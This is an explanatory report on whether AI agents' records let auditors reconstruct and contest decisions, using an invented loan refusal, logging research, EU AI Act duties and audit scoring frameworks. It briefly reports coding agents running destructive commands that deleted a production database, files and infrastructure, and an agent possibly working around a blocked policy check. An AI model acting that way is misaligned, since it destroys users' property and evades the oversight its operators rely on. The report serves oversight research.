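# Measuring whether an AI system's records let auditors reconstruct and contest its decisions

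## What makes an AI system inspectable, as opposed to well recorded?

Inspectability is the degree to which an outsider can use the record of an AI system's decision to reconstruct that decision, check it against a rule and challenge it. Many papers call the same property auditability. The outsider may be a regulator, an auditor, a court or the person subject to the decision.

Inspectability has become more important as AI agents have spread. An AI agent is a language model (a program that learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it) that takes actions through tools, such as querying a database or sending an email. A chatbot's user can judge its answer by reading it, but an agent may open a dozen files and change a database entry before anybody sees a result, so anyone who wants to judge its work afterwards depends on what it left behind. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang,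 Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a Deloitte survey in which 74% of companies expected to make at least moderate use of agents within two years, while 21% reported a mature way of governing them.

A record is everything a system preserves about a decision: logs, inputs, outputs, the versions of software and documents in use, approvals and stated reasons. The trace is the part of the record that lists an agent's steps in order, such as model calls, tool calls and their results. Developers produce traces through instrumentation, which means wrapping an agent's operations in small pieces of code that create an entry for each one. Wang and colleagues, who surveyed 90 studies of agent logs, describe the entries as semi-structured. The tracing software sets fixed fields for details such as the type of step, the name of the model and which step started which, while the contents, such as retrieved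 documents and the model's messages, are mostly free text.

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit, roughly, as a systematic and independent evaluation of a system or process, based on evidence and usually made against preset standards. For a single decision, the auditor's basic task is to reconstruct from the record what the system decided, on what inputs, under which rule and on whose authority. Contesting a decision means challenging it with enough evidence to trigger a review.

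### A refused loan and two records of it

In an invented case, a lender's AI agent handles a loan application. It reads the applicant's credit file and the lender's policy document, finds that the applicant's score of 612 is below the threshold of 620, and declines. An employee approves the refusal, and eight months later the applicant objects.

Suppose the lender could have kept either of two records. Record A is a 40-megabyte trace of every prompt, tool call and result, but it doesn't identify the version of the policy document or link the agent's citations to their sources. Record B is only 60 kilobytes and does both.

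An auditor can establish from record A that the agent opened a policy document at a certain minute and that the text it got back contains the number 620. The auditor can't establish whether that text was the policy in force that day. If the lender had lowered the threshold to 610 a week earlier and the agent read an old copy, a score of 612 should have passed, and the auditor could search all 40 megabytes without finding out. Record A also doesn't link the agent's reasons to specific evidence. If the agent gave "recent missed payments" as a further reason and cited the credit file, the auditor would have to guess which of the file's many entries the agent meant, or whether there was one at all.

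With record B, both checks are short. The auditor compares the policy version with the lender's list of policies in force, then follows each citation to its passage. The lender must also have kept the old policy, because a version number that points to a deleted file is of little use. But record B also has gaps, and an engineer who wants to know why the agent needed several attempts to open the credit file would much rather have record A.

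An auditor can ask whether a record is sufficient, meaning that it contains what is needed to answer a particular question about a particular decision, but it makes little sense to call either record good or bad outright. Record B, unlike record A, is sufficient to answer "Which policy did the agent apply?" Neither record shows that the score of 612 was correct, since the credit file might include a stranger's debt. With record B, though, the applicant could point to the entry and dispute it.

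### Explainability and monitoring

Explainability concerns why a model computes what it does, such as which features of the credit file pulled the score down to 612, or what inside the language model led it to write "decline". An auditor can learn a lot about the decision without those answers. Verma and colleagues treat a system as auditable if it can be independently evaluated against set standards, whether or not it is transparent or explainable. Explainability does help the auditor, as they note, but a lender can record the policy version, the threshold and the name of the approving employee however opaque its model is. Even a complete account of the model's inner workings would not settle whether that employee had the authority to approve refusals.

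The reasons an agent writes out for itself fall somewhere in between. They are part of the record, and an auditor can check them against the sources they cite. But reading the record more closely will not show whether those reasons led the model to its decision.

Monitoring means watching a system while it runs, in order to step in. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities in AI safety with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, distinguishes it from auditability. In the companion report on AI agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out ten principles for managing risks. The auditability principle requires that authorised parties be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after a run. Another principle, runtime assurance, covers live checks that an agent still behaves as it did when it passed its tests, so that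 people can correct any drift before it does harm.

The loan case shows why a company needs both. Someone monitoring the agent would probably have noticed nothing, because a refusal at 612 against a threshold of 620 looks normal. If there was a fault, it lay in an outdated document that nobody had reason to check until the applicant complained.

The Singapore principle describes the ability to reconstruct a decision, but the practical guidance beneath it is largely a list of things to log. Bengio and colleagues advise developers to capture inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces, including the plans the agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. That last item is close to the citation links that record A lacks. A developer could log everything on the list and still not record the version of the governing rule.

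### Why quantity became the usual measure

A script can count megabytes, events per run, completed fields and days of retention for a million loan applications without anyone understanding the decisions recorded. To test whether a record can answer an applicant's objection, someone has to think of the objection and then try to answer it from the record. Tracing software also makes large records easy to produce, since a single wrapper logs every call that passes through it. There have also been few alternatives to counting. Verma and colleagues name the lack of standard audit tools and metrics among the main obstacles to auditing AI.

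Even careful researchers tend to assess records by what they contain. In their survey, Wang and colleagues compare logging methods on ten criteria, most of which ask whether a method captures a given kind of information: inputs and results, timings and costs, reasoning that the agent made explicit, permissions. Some of these are demanding. For example, a log of which agent did what gets no credit for permissions unless it also includes the permission that determined whether the action was allowed. Record A would still do well on most of the ten, and none of them mentions the version of the rule that the agent applied. Wang and colleagues are more cautious in their conclusion, where they say that detailed logs may still fall short as evidence.

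Larger logs also create a security risk. Bengio and colleagues report a warning from Google that logs themselves become a target for attackers because they may contain sensitive details, as forty megabytes about one person's finances would.

Then there is the law. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, a class that includes credit assessment, as the National Law Review noted in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). One of those duties is logging. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, in the wording that preceded an amendment of July 2026, a high-risk system must be technically able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must serve three purposes:

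- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or has undergone a substantial modification;
- helping the provider to monitor the system after its sale;
- helping the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to monitor its operation.

Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems, so a lender has no such list to follow. The biometric logs must show when each use began and ended, which reference database the system checked, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. This list resembles record B more than record A, since it covers what the system compared the input with and who checked the outcome.

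According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, again in the wording from before the amendment, deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep them as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires. The loan applicant objected after eight months, so if the general rule applied and the lender kept its logs only for the minimum period, both records would be gone. A bank would have to check financial services law for the period.

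Neither duty binds the lender yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the amendment of July 2026, moved the starting dates for the parts of the Act that contain both articles:

| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses in the Act's Annex III, such as credit assessment and recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
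| Systems classed as high-risk through the product legislation in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market or in service before the relevant date come under these duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private lender that installs its agent in the summer of 2027 and does not change the design may therefore never be required to have an Article 12 log. The Commission must also write guidelines on how both articles apply, which could make the duties more specific.

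These articles require that logs exist and that companies keep them for a time. Article 12 gives three purposes for the logs, two of which are forms of monitoring and the other the detection of risks or modifications. It does not include answering one person's objection. The affected person's right to an explanation is in Article 86, as Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*.

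*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* reads Article 12 more strictly, arguing that ordinary system logs fail to meet it wherever people and AI share high-risk work. It attributes many serious failures in such work to unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that existed only on paper, which a log of inputs, outputs and errors misses. In the loan case, the log would show that the employee clicked "approve", but not whether they had opened the credit file first. The diagnosis seems right, but this reading of the law asks for more than Article 12 spells out, and a company that wants to do the minimum will follow only the explicit wording.

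### What financial auditors already separate

Financial auditors dealt with the same confusion long before AI agents existed. The International Standards on Auditing, or ISAs, are rules that auditors in many countries follow when they examine a company's accounts. ISA 500, the standard on audit evidence, distinguishes sufficient evidence from appropriate evidence. "Sufficient" there refers to quantity and "appropriate" to quality. The distinction is easy to defend: a thousand invoices from the wrong year prove nothing about this year's sales, and neither do two thousand. (The vocabulary is awkward, because sufficiency in the sense used for the loan records depends on the question, and sometimes a single line is enough.)

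ISA 230, the standard on audit documentation, comes closer to a usable test. Under it, an experienced auditor who is new to the job should be able to understand the work from its file. That file holds the auditor's own working papers, so the test applies to an AI agent only by analogy. The analogy is good because in both cases the file must be understandable without help from whoever produced it. Asking an agent eight months later why it declined a loan would produce new text, quite possibly from a newer model, and no evidence about the original decision.

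An experienced credit auditor who has never dealt with this lender can reconstruct the decision from record B, but cannot get past the policy version with record A. The size of the records would not have predicted this difference.

Several tests of AI records involve giving people the record and seeing what they can do with it. Researchers can list an auditor's questions and score a record on which of them auditors can answer from it, with a penalty for overclaims, where someone wrongly calls the record sufficient to answer a question. Digital forensics adds a test of forensic readiness, which is whether an organisation has prepared, before anything goes wrong, to have usable evidence at an acceptable cost. Investigators can work from the record alone and earn credit only for conclusions that the evidence establishes. Engineers can rerun the decision from its saved state with one thing changed,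 say a score of 621, and see whether the refusal becomes an approval. Organisers can hide a known fault in a system and see whether auditors find it. The applicant, or a stand-in, can use the record to try to build a challenge strong enough to make the lender reconsider.

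## Does recording more make decisions easier to reconstruct?

Recording more helps up to a point, since an auditor with no record has nothing to reconstruct from. Lim (2026), in *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax*, measured the benefit by simulating a payments operator that rents its AI model from an outside vendor. A scripted agent reviewed invented payment disputes and recommended actions such as holding or releasing the money. Some of its recommendations were serious failures. The operator could diagnose 0% of these failures afterwards without logs of the agent's inputs and outputs, 37.41% with partial logs, and 78.57% with complete logs.

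The simulation covered 1.35 million cases, which makes these percentages look firmer than they are. The program counted a failure as diagnosed if the available evidence was sufficient to reconstruct what had happened, without anyone actually diagnosing it. Complete logs counted as evidence, so some rise was built in, and its size depends on the rule for what counts as sufficient. Lim presents the experiment as a test of whether such access can be measured at all, and says that it is not evidence about real payment systems.

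The logs also varied together with other settings. The simulation had seven settings, including input-output logs, tool-call logs and control over the model's version, and Lim chose 20 of the 972 possible combinations. Diagnosis succeeded in 99.87% of failures when the operator could fix the model's version, in 83.00% when the vendor only announced changes, and in 5.31% when neither was the case. Since the program never counted a failure without input-output logs as diagnosed, an average of 99.87% is possible only if practically all the combinations with a fixed version also had those logs. These averages therefore don't show how much of the rise to 78.57% came from the logs themselves. The version result still suggests that a small addition to the records could help, because the name of a model version takes up only a few bytes.

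When developers log more, they mostly get more of what is easy to capture. Wang and colleagues found that agent logs usually contain a lot of operational detail, such as inputs, results and timings, but less often include the agent's reasons or permissions, which developers have to expose deliberately. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a log that records every database call but omits the queries and the data returned. The paper proposes separate scores for whether the important actions are recorded and whether the record has enough detail to reconstruct them. This log would score well on coverage, but an auditor couldn't tell from it what the agent had looked up.

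### Measuring what remains uncertain

Information theory provides a way to measure how much uncertainty a record removes. Entropy is uncertainty measured in bits. For n equally likely possibilities, it is log₂ n, roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to find the right one. Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty that remains after someone reads the record.

Suppose the auditor of the refused loan starts with four explanations and thinks them equally likely:

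1. The agent correctly applied the policy in force.
2. The agent applied an outdated copy of the policy.
3. The agent used a threshold that appears in no policy.
4. The agent used another applicant's score.

Four possible explanations leave the auditor with log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty. Record A, the 40-megabyte trace, contains a policy text with the number 620 and the applicant's own credit file with a score of 612, so the auditor can rule out an invented threshold and the wrong applicant. But without a version number, the auditor can't tell whether the policy was current or outdated, so log₂ 2 = 1 bit remains. Record B, at 60 kilobytes, links to the same two passages and identifies the policy version, which leaves one explanation and log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

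If the explanations are not equally likely, the uncertainty left after reading a particular record r is

H(X | r) = −Σ p(x | r) log₂ p(x | r),

where x runs over the explanations and p(x | r) is the probability of each, given the record. An auditor who knows that this lender seldom leaves old policies lying around might, after reading record A, put 90% on the current policy and 10% on an outdated one. That leaves 0.47 bits.

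Conditional entropy is the average of this quantity over all the records a logging method could have produced. If the agent had used another applicant's score or invented a threshold, a trace like record A would have shown it and left no uncertainty. With four equally likely explanations, logging in the style of record A therefore leaves 1 bit of uncertainty half the time and 0 bits the other half, for an average of 0.5 bits, compared with 0 for logging in the style of record B.

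On this measure, adding to a record can never make it worse, but it can easily make no difference. Another 40 megabytes of tool calls would not help the auditor of record A unless something in them was relevant to the policy version.

The weak point of this score is that it covers only the explanations the auditor thought to list. If the auditor adds a fifth, that the credit file included a stranger's debt, record B can't rule it out and no longer scores zero bits.

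### Choosing log entries by what they settle

Programmers have a similar problem when they decide where to put log statements, the lines of code that write log entries. *Log20* (Zhao, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2017) presents a tool that decides for them. The name refers to the game of twenty questions, because each log statement works like a yes-or-no question about whether the program reached a certain point.

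The tool is meant to identify the path, meaning the particular steps a program took to handle a request. It samples the program in normal use and counts how often each path occurs. The user sets a limit on the overhead, such as an average of three log entries per request, and the tool looks for the set of log statements that leaves the least entropy within that limit. Checking every possible set would take far too long, so the tool uses an approximation.

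Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a short program that finds the largest of three numbers. The program has nine possible paths, so its entropy is 3.17 bits if they are equally likely. A log statement at the line that returns an error for faulty input leaves 2.67 bits, because only one of the nine paths reaches it. A statement at the line that updates the maximum leaves 1.28 bits and writes 1.33 entries per run on average. Adding another statement at the comparison before that line reduces the entropy to zero and produces four entries per run.

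They also tested the tool on real software, including HDFS, which stores files across many machines. Without logs, the uncertainty about how HDFS had handled a request was 6.41 bits, equivalent to about 85 equally likely paths.

| HDFS logging | Entries per request | Bits left | Entries Log20 needed to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' default | 3.87 | 3.71 | 0.22 |
| Developers' debug mode | 2,434.92 | 3.21 | 0.32 |

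Debug mode wrote more than 600 times as many entries as the default but removed only half a bit more uncertainty. This is strong evidence against using the number of entries to measure how easily decisions can be reconstructed.

Zhao and colleagues took 41 failures that HDFS users had reported and judged whether each set of log statements would help to narrow down the cause. At the same overhead as the default logs, Log20's statements left only 0.61 bits of entropy, but they helped in 28 failures, compared with 27 for the default logs. This is partly because the entropy calculation describes normal use, while failures often happen on paths that the program rarely or never takes, where developers had already put error messages. In one failure, the crucial fact was the size of a file block, which a developer had logged. Log20 left it out because the size did not affect which path the program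 took.

An auditor of AI agents should expect the same gap. A record could identify every step the lender's agent took without showing which policy the agent read.

### How much of a log can go

Security researchers have approached the problem from the other end, by starting with an enormous log and deleting most of it. An operating system's audit log notes each time a program opens a file, starts another program or contacts the network, and can exceed a terabyte per machine in a month. Researchers had usually defended their deletion methods by showing that an analyst could still answer a chosen question about a particular attack. Michael, Mink and colleagues (2020), in *On the Forensic Validity of Approximated Audit Logs*, considered this anecdotal. They measured what share of the relevant entries survived, under three definitions of relevance:

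- Every entry counts, in case attackers are communicating through something as obscure as the timing of operations.
- An entry counts if it records a new flow of information. If a program writes to a file twice and reads nothing in between, the second write doesn't count.
- An entry counts if it records a new flow of information and belongs only to the attack, and not also to normal activity.

They staged six attacks, marked the entries on each attack's path by hand, and applied five deletion methods. The table gives the results under the attack-only definition. It also gives the reduction in log size, which they measured on logs from a separate US military research exercise.

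| Method | What it deletes | Log removed | Attack evidence kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causality-preserving reduction | Entries that record no new flow of information | 23% | 100% |
| Garbage collection | Entries about files and programs that no longer exist | 38% | 96–99% |
| LogApprox | Repetitive file activity that fits learned patterns | 65% | 100% |
| Dependence-preserving reduction (two variants) | Entries not needed to trace which files and programs were connected | 85% and 91% | 7–94% |

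LogApprox scores 100%, but Michael and colleagues designed both the method and the definition behind that score. When every new flow of information counted, it kept as little as 36% in its worst case. An investigation can still succeed when a method scores low, because one surviving entry may be all the analyst needs. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers could still identify an attack after applying dependence-preserving reduction to a log. Avoiding hand-picked questions made the measure more general, but it also means that an entry naming the crucial file counts no more than any other.

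*FAuST* (Inam, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) continued this work with a system for testing deletion methods and finding those that work well together. *When is logging sufficient?* (Olegård and Axelsson, 2024) points out that most research has filtered conventional logs without establishing what they should contain. Deciding what to record seems the more serious problem for AI systems, because no method of shortening record A will produce the missing version number.

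### When more of the same cannot help

Record A lacks diagnosability, a term from control theory, the study of how to steer machines and keep track of their condition. *Diagnosability of Discrete-Event Systems* (Sampath, Sengupta and colleagues, 1995) describes a machine as a source of events, some of which its sensors report and some of which, including faults, they miss. The machine is diagnosable if, within a fixed number of steps after any fault, it produces a sequence of reported events that no fault-free run could have produced.

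More exactly, let P(s) be the record of a run s, meaning the events left after the unseen ones are erased. For each kind of fault, there must be a number n such that if s contains the fault followed by at least n more events, then every run t with P(t) = P(s) also contains that kind of fault. If there is no such n, a run with the fault and a run without it can produce the same record no matter how many events follow the fault.

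The loan agent produces such a pair if it reads the current policy in one run and an outdated copy in the other, since record A would look the same in both. Even if the lender logged ten times as many prompts and results of this kind, the auditor still couldn't tell from them which version the agent had read.

Entropy can hide this sort of failure because it is an average. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 loans hardly affects it, even if the record never reveals that fault. Diagnosability applies to each fault separately, however rare. Engineers can check it before anything goes wrong if they have a complete model of what the machine might do. Nobody has one for a language model with access to tools, so engineers can't run the formal check on AI agents. They can still run an agent with and without a known fault and compare the records. If nothing in the records distinguishes the two runs,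 the log needs another field. A difference shows that the log can reveal that fault under those conditions, but it may not reveal other faults, or the same fault under other conditions.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) applies similar reasoning to agents. In its formal model, an auditor can't support certain claims without particular records, whatever else the log contains. For example, an authorisation must be tied to the exact details of the action. If the agent could have changed the figures after an employee clicked "approve", the click doesn't establish that the employee approved a refusal based on those figures. The paper also proposes, but does not carry out, a test in which researchers would delete entries from complete records and check whether auditors recognise that the question can no longer be decided.

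A missing log entry can help explain a failure. In one of the HDFS failures that Zhao and colleagues studied, a missing entry showed that a function that should have cleared some memory never ran on one machine. This inference works only if the function would certainly have left an entry when it ran. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore requires that auditors be able to tell a missing record from an action that never happened. If the lender's log has gaps, an auditor who finds no approval for a refusal can't tell whether it was never approved or the approval just wasn't recorded.

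### The costs of a large record

Conditional entropy assumes a reader who takes in the whole record and draws every conclusion it supports. That assumption is reasonable for a short run. The agents in *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), a study of fault detection, typically produced tens to a few hundred trace entries, which a patient person could read.

In longer runs, decisions can be hard to reconstruct even when they are recorded. Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who used coding agents daily or almost daily, for runs that lasted from under half an hour to more than 19 hours. All 12 said they had difficulty recovering what an agent had decided and why. In an example from the paper, a researcher returns in the morning to 46 experiments and 166 reports. Overnight, the agent narrowed six families of models to two and adopted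 a scoring threshold that discarded partly correct answers. The transcript contains both decisions, but the researcher doesn't know to look for them.

Suh and colleagues then built Atlas, a workspace that displays a run as a branching tree of the options the agent pursued or rejected, with links to what it produced. Fourteen people each reviewed two long runs, one in Atlas and one in an ordinary workspace with a chat window and files. Participants reported that Atlas made the agent's decisions clearer and took substantially less effort to use. Both workspaces included the complete transcript and all the outputs, so the way Atlas organised the record probably accounts for much of the difference. These are the participants' own ratings, so they don't establish that anyone understood the decisions more accurately, and a neat diagram can make people confident in a wrong reading.

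Storage needs are easier to calculate. For a million loan applications, records like A would take up 40 terabytes and records like B 60 gigabytes. A bank can afford 40 terabytes, but size also affects how long companies keep their logs and how quickly they can search them. Michael and colleagues report that companies often purge audit logs within days, and that even a simple query to trace an event's cause can take days. With a fixed amount of storage, the lender could keep records like B more than 600 times as long as records like A. For an applicant who objects after eight months, this longer retention may well matter more than any detail in record A.

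Recording more also exposes more personal data. Every time the agent opens the credit file, record A gains another copy of it, so the applicant's missed payments end up in a log that engineers may consult for unrelated reasons. EU data protection law requires organisations to limit personal data to what their purpose needs, and possible future usefulness is a poorly defined purpose. Record B exposes less because it only points to the relevant entries, but the lender must then keep the credit file as it stood on the day of the decision. Blacking out the missed payments later would hide them from a thief, but it would also prevent the applicant from showing that they belonged to somebody else.

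## How can a record be scored against an auditor's questions?

A lender that can't keep everything has to decide which parts of a record are worth the storage and the exposure. It can start by listing the questions an auditor is likely to ask about a refused loan, then checking whether the record contains the answer to each one. A check only for whether a log exists would pass both record A and record B, although only record B identifies the policy version.

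An auditor can draw questions from what a system's makers say about it. Fernsel, Kalff and Simbeck, in *Audits for Trust*, tried this on Moodle, an open-source course platform with a machine-learning feature that predicts which students will drop out. They drew seven claims from Moodle's documentation and related publications. For each, they worked out what evidence an auditor would need, such as documentation, logs, source code or data, and whether the auditor could access it.

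| Claim about the dropout predictions | Could an auditor check it? |
|---|---|
| They are accurate enough for real use | No |
| The two indicators behind them are valid | No |
| They reduce dropout from online courses | No |
| They work equally well wherever students live and whatever their finances | No |
| Moodle marks them as AI-generated | Yes, and the evidence contradicts it |
| Those concerned can decide whether to use them | Yes, and it is partly true |
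| They comply with EU data protection law | Yes, by reading the source code |

An auditor can't verify how accurate Moodle's model is, even though Moodle has public code, logs a great deal, and displays explanations with its predictions. There is no public test data, and Moodle's built-in evaluation tool returns a few summary figures and discards the predictions behind them.

The table also shows that this kind of score rates the evidence, not the system. The claim about marking predictions is false, but it rightly counts as auditable because the record lets an auditor prove it false. The total of three out of seven is less helpful, because the four claims that nobody outside could check include those about accuracy and fairness, which a student flagged as a likely dropout would probably care about most.

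### Five things to establish about an action

Claims like Moodle's vary by product. *Auditable Agents* offers a general list for AI agents, based on the idea that a defensible verdict about an action has five parts, each with two measures.

| Dimension | What the auditor must establish | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened | Share of relevant actions that appear in the record; share of the necessary fields that survive for those actions |
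| Lifecycle coverage | In what context it happened | Share of the run's phases that the record shows; total length of the phases it misses |
| Policy checkability | Whether it complied with the rules | Share of rules that the record can decide; delay between a violation and the moment the record reveals it |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible | Share of actions that the auditor can trace all the way back to whoever started them; average length of the chain recovered |
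| Evidence integrity | Whether the evidence is trustworthy | Strength of the protection against alteration; time needed to verify it |

Auditors need context because the same action can have different histories. In an example from the paper, an agent looks up customer records and sends an email. A policy check had blocked an earlier version of the email, and a person had then approved a reworded one. If the log contains only the lookup and the final email, the auditor can't tell an ordinary run from one in which the agent found a way around a rule.

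The measures are paired because either one can mislead by itself. A record that shows 90% of a run's phases may be missing one step or a thousand, depending on the length of the missing phase. Similarly, a log could name the program that called a credit agency but omit the agent that delegated the job to it and the employee who gave the agent the task. The auditor would then know only who acted last, who is usually not the only one responsible.

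Most of these measures are hard to use in a real audit, because calculating the share of relevant actions that were recorded requires knowing how many there were, including any missing from the record. Developers know this number when they stage a test themselves, but an auditor reviewing a refused loan has only the record and can't count what isn't in it. *Auditable Agents* describes a similar problem with phases, where an auditor can't tell whether a phase missing from the log went unrecorded or never happened, and suggests that systems explicitly mark when each phase begins and ends.

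Policy checkability is easier to measure on a real record, because the auditor can check the rules one by one. The paper limits this to structural policies, which are rules that a program can check, such as a requirement for approval before the agent uses a certain tool. Each check finds that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that the record doesn't have enough information to tell. The score is the share of rules for which the check finds either compliance or a violation.

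### How one missing field defeats many rules

*Auditable Agents* includes a short proof about that undecidable outcome. Let F be the set of fields needed to decide a rule, and let R be all the fields that an auditor can recover from every entry relevant to it. The rule is decidable only if

F ⊆ R,

that is, if every field in F is also in R. If one necessary field appears in none of the relevant entries, the condition fails and the rule is undecidable. The number of entries does not come into it. The paper concedes that this is no deep result, and it does follow almost directly from the definition, but the consequence is easy to overlook when a log is very long.

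A missing field also tends to affect several rules at once. The lender might require its agent to apply the policy in force on the day of the application, never to use a withdrawn policy, and to follow special terms for applications already under way when a policy changed. An auditor can't use record A to check whether the agent followed any of these rules, because all three depend on the policy version. If the lender has 30 rules and the auditor can check the other 27, record A scores 90%, and the applicant's objection concerns the rules in the remaining 10%.

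The condition is a little too strict if read literally. Suppose a credit score must come from an approved agency and be less than 30 days old. If the record shows that the score was 90 days old, the auditor can establish a violation even if the record doesn't name the agency. A missing field always prevents the auditor from confirming that the agent complied with such a rule, but the auditor may still be able to show that the agent broke it.

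It is also safer to define F as the facts that an auditor must establish, rather than as a list of field names, and let developers choose how to record them. For example, a digital fingerprint computed from the policy file would identify the policy as well as a version number would.

This method cannot check many important rules. In one of the paper's examples, an agent should not disclose information that could identify a customer, and applying that rule takes judgement. *Auditable Agents* also reports no audit that measured all five dimensions on the same system, so it remains unclear how the scores would relate to one another.

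### Scoring the record property by property

Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI*, proposes a score that an auditor could calculate from whatever evidence has survived. The model (DEMM) is a response to what Solozobov calls the container fallacy, the assumption that a log, ledger or other container of evidence is sufficient for an audit just because it exists.

DEMM defines sufficiency as a relation between three things:

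S ⊆ Q × P × 2^E.

Q is the set of questions an outsider is entitled to ask, P is the set of properties a decision has, and E is the set of available kinds of evidence. 2^E is the set of all combinations of those kinds, since an auditor may need to use several together. S contains each triple of a question, a property and a combination of evidence in which the evidence is sufficient to establish the property for that question. For the question "Was 620 the right threshold that day?" and the property "policy basis", record A alone is not sufficient, but it might be if combined with a log from the lender's document system that shows which file the agent received.

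The eight properties are who acted, on whose authority, what the agent was allowed to do, which policy applied, what the decision was based on, which data and resources it touched, which versions and settings were in use, and how well the evidence can be verified. Solozobov's software for applying the model merges the first two, leaving seven, and assigns each to a category that earns a certain amount of credit.

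| Category | Meaning | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Fully fillable | The evidence establishes the property | 1 |
| Partially fillable | The evidence establishes some of it | 0.5 by default |
| Structurally unfillable | The evidence can't establish it | 0 |
| Opaque | The answer lies inside the AI model | 1 |
| Conflicting | Different sources disagree | Not yet scored |

The completeness of a record r is the average credit:

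completeness(r) = Σ w(p) / 7,

where w(p) is the credit for property p and the sum runs over all seven.

Solozobov ran the software on 140 synthetic scenarios, with 20 for each of six arrangements of AI agents and 20 for an ordinary rule-based system without agents. Half of the agent scenarios took place entirely on one platform that kept structured records. In the rest, the work crossed into other software, such as a web browser or an outside tool server.

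| System | Within one platform | Across software boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based, no agents | 100.0% | not tested |
| Agent with human approval | 94.3% | 79.3% |
| Single agent | 85.0% | 71.1% |
| Several agents | 67.5% | 53.6% |

This order is plausible because an approval step records a named person, whereas agents that delegate to one another can leave it unclear who authorised what. Across all 140 scenarios, the evidence fully established the actor and their authority in only 19.3% and could not establish the policy at all in 27.1%.

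Still, the scenarios don't confirm that real systems follow this order, because Solozobov wrote both the program that generated the evidence and the rules that graded it. Those rules lower the grades of certain arrangements based on Solozobov's theory of how they fail. Solozobov calls this the paper's most serious weakness and presents the results as a demonstration that the method runs.

### What the completeness score hides

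The formula has problems that better scenarios would not fix. Opaque reasoning gets full credit in all 140 cases, so every system starts with one point out of seven. A score of 53.6% is 3.75 points. Without the automatic point, the score on the other six properties is 2.75 out of six, or about 46%.

Another property, what the agent was allowed to do, also earned full credit every time because the generator always supplied a snapshot of the agent's settings. Excluding it as well leaves 1.75 points over five properties, or 35%. No system in these scenarios could have scored below 29%.

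Solozobov credits opaque reasoning because nobody can reliably reconstruct a language model's internal reasoning from a log. The paper argues that auditors should instead ask whether the step stayed within its authorisation, so DEMM accepts a description of the model's inputs, constraints and permitted outputs in place of its reasoning. This is a sensible substitute for an auditor interested in authority. But it doesn't tell an applicant what the refusal was based on, so a full point overstates how well the record answers that question.

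The credit is harder to defend in the three real incidents that Solozobov scored. In each, users reported that a coding agent had run a destructive command. A Replit agent deleted a company's production database in July 2025, a Cursor agent issued a command to erase a user's files that August, and in February 2026 Claude Code wiped the infrastructure of a course platform. Working from public reports, Solozobov gave all three the same score:

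(2 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0 + 1) / 7 = 57.1%.

The two zeros were for the policy and for the limits on what the agent was allowed to do. Those limits are a large part of what is supposed to replace the missing reasoning, yet the reasoning still earned its point. Excluding reasoning from the score leaves three points out of six, or 50%. The scores describe what became public about these incidents, and the companies may hold much better records.

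The loan case shows a more general weakness of averaging, which treats the properties as interchangeable even though they aren't for someone with one particular objection. Suppose record A establishes five of the seven properties, its reasoning is opaque, and the policy is missing. It scores 6/7, or 86%, but the auditor can't use it to find out which policy applied. A record that identifies the policy but doesn't show the loan file after the refusal also scores 86%, and the auditor can use it to answer the applicant's question.

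Solozobov acknowledges that a high score on one property can offset a zero on another in the average, and the software also reports each category separately. The separate results are more useful to the loan auditor than the average because they show what to request from the lender.

### Testing for overclaims

DEMM scores records. Solozobov (2026), in *DEMM-Bench*, goes a step further and scores the methods that people might use to judge records. The benchmark covers eight kinds of record, including reasoning logs, signed delegations of authority, graphs that show how one step led to another, and logs from a firewall that screens an agent's tool calls. Each kind appears in eight conditions, which makes 64 synthetic cases:

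- the complete record;
- no evidence of delegation or approval;
- no evidence of the policy;
- no information about versions and settings;
- conflicting identities;
- broken links between steps;
- only the final action;
- only documents written afterwards.

A scoring method classifies each case's record as sufficient or insufficient. The benchmark labels only the eight complete records sufficient. The overclaim rate is the share of all cases in which the method classifies a record as sufficient but the benchmark labels it insufficient. Solozobov compared five simple rules with a scorer that assesses each property, and included two trivial methods that each give the same answer for every case.

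| Method | Called sufficient | Overclaims | Overclaim rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "sufficient" | 64 | 56 | 87.5% |
| Is there a trace? | 56 | 48 | 75% |
| Is there a file in a valid format? | 56 | 48 | 75% |
| Is there a ledger or signed entry? | 40 | 32 | 50% |
| Are four standard kinds of document present? | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| Does the record pass the validator for its kind? | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| Property-level scorer | 8 | 0 | 0% |
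| Always "insufficient" | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Approving every record that contained a trace was barely better than approving everything. This rule caught only eight of the 56 insufficient records, the ones that held only later documents and so had no trace. It approved all eight records in which the policy was missing. Its 75% overclaim rate depends on the mix of cases. If half of the cases had been complete, the rule would have overclaimed on about 43%.

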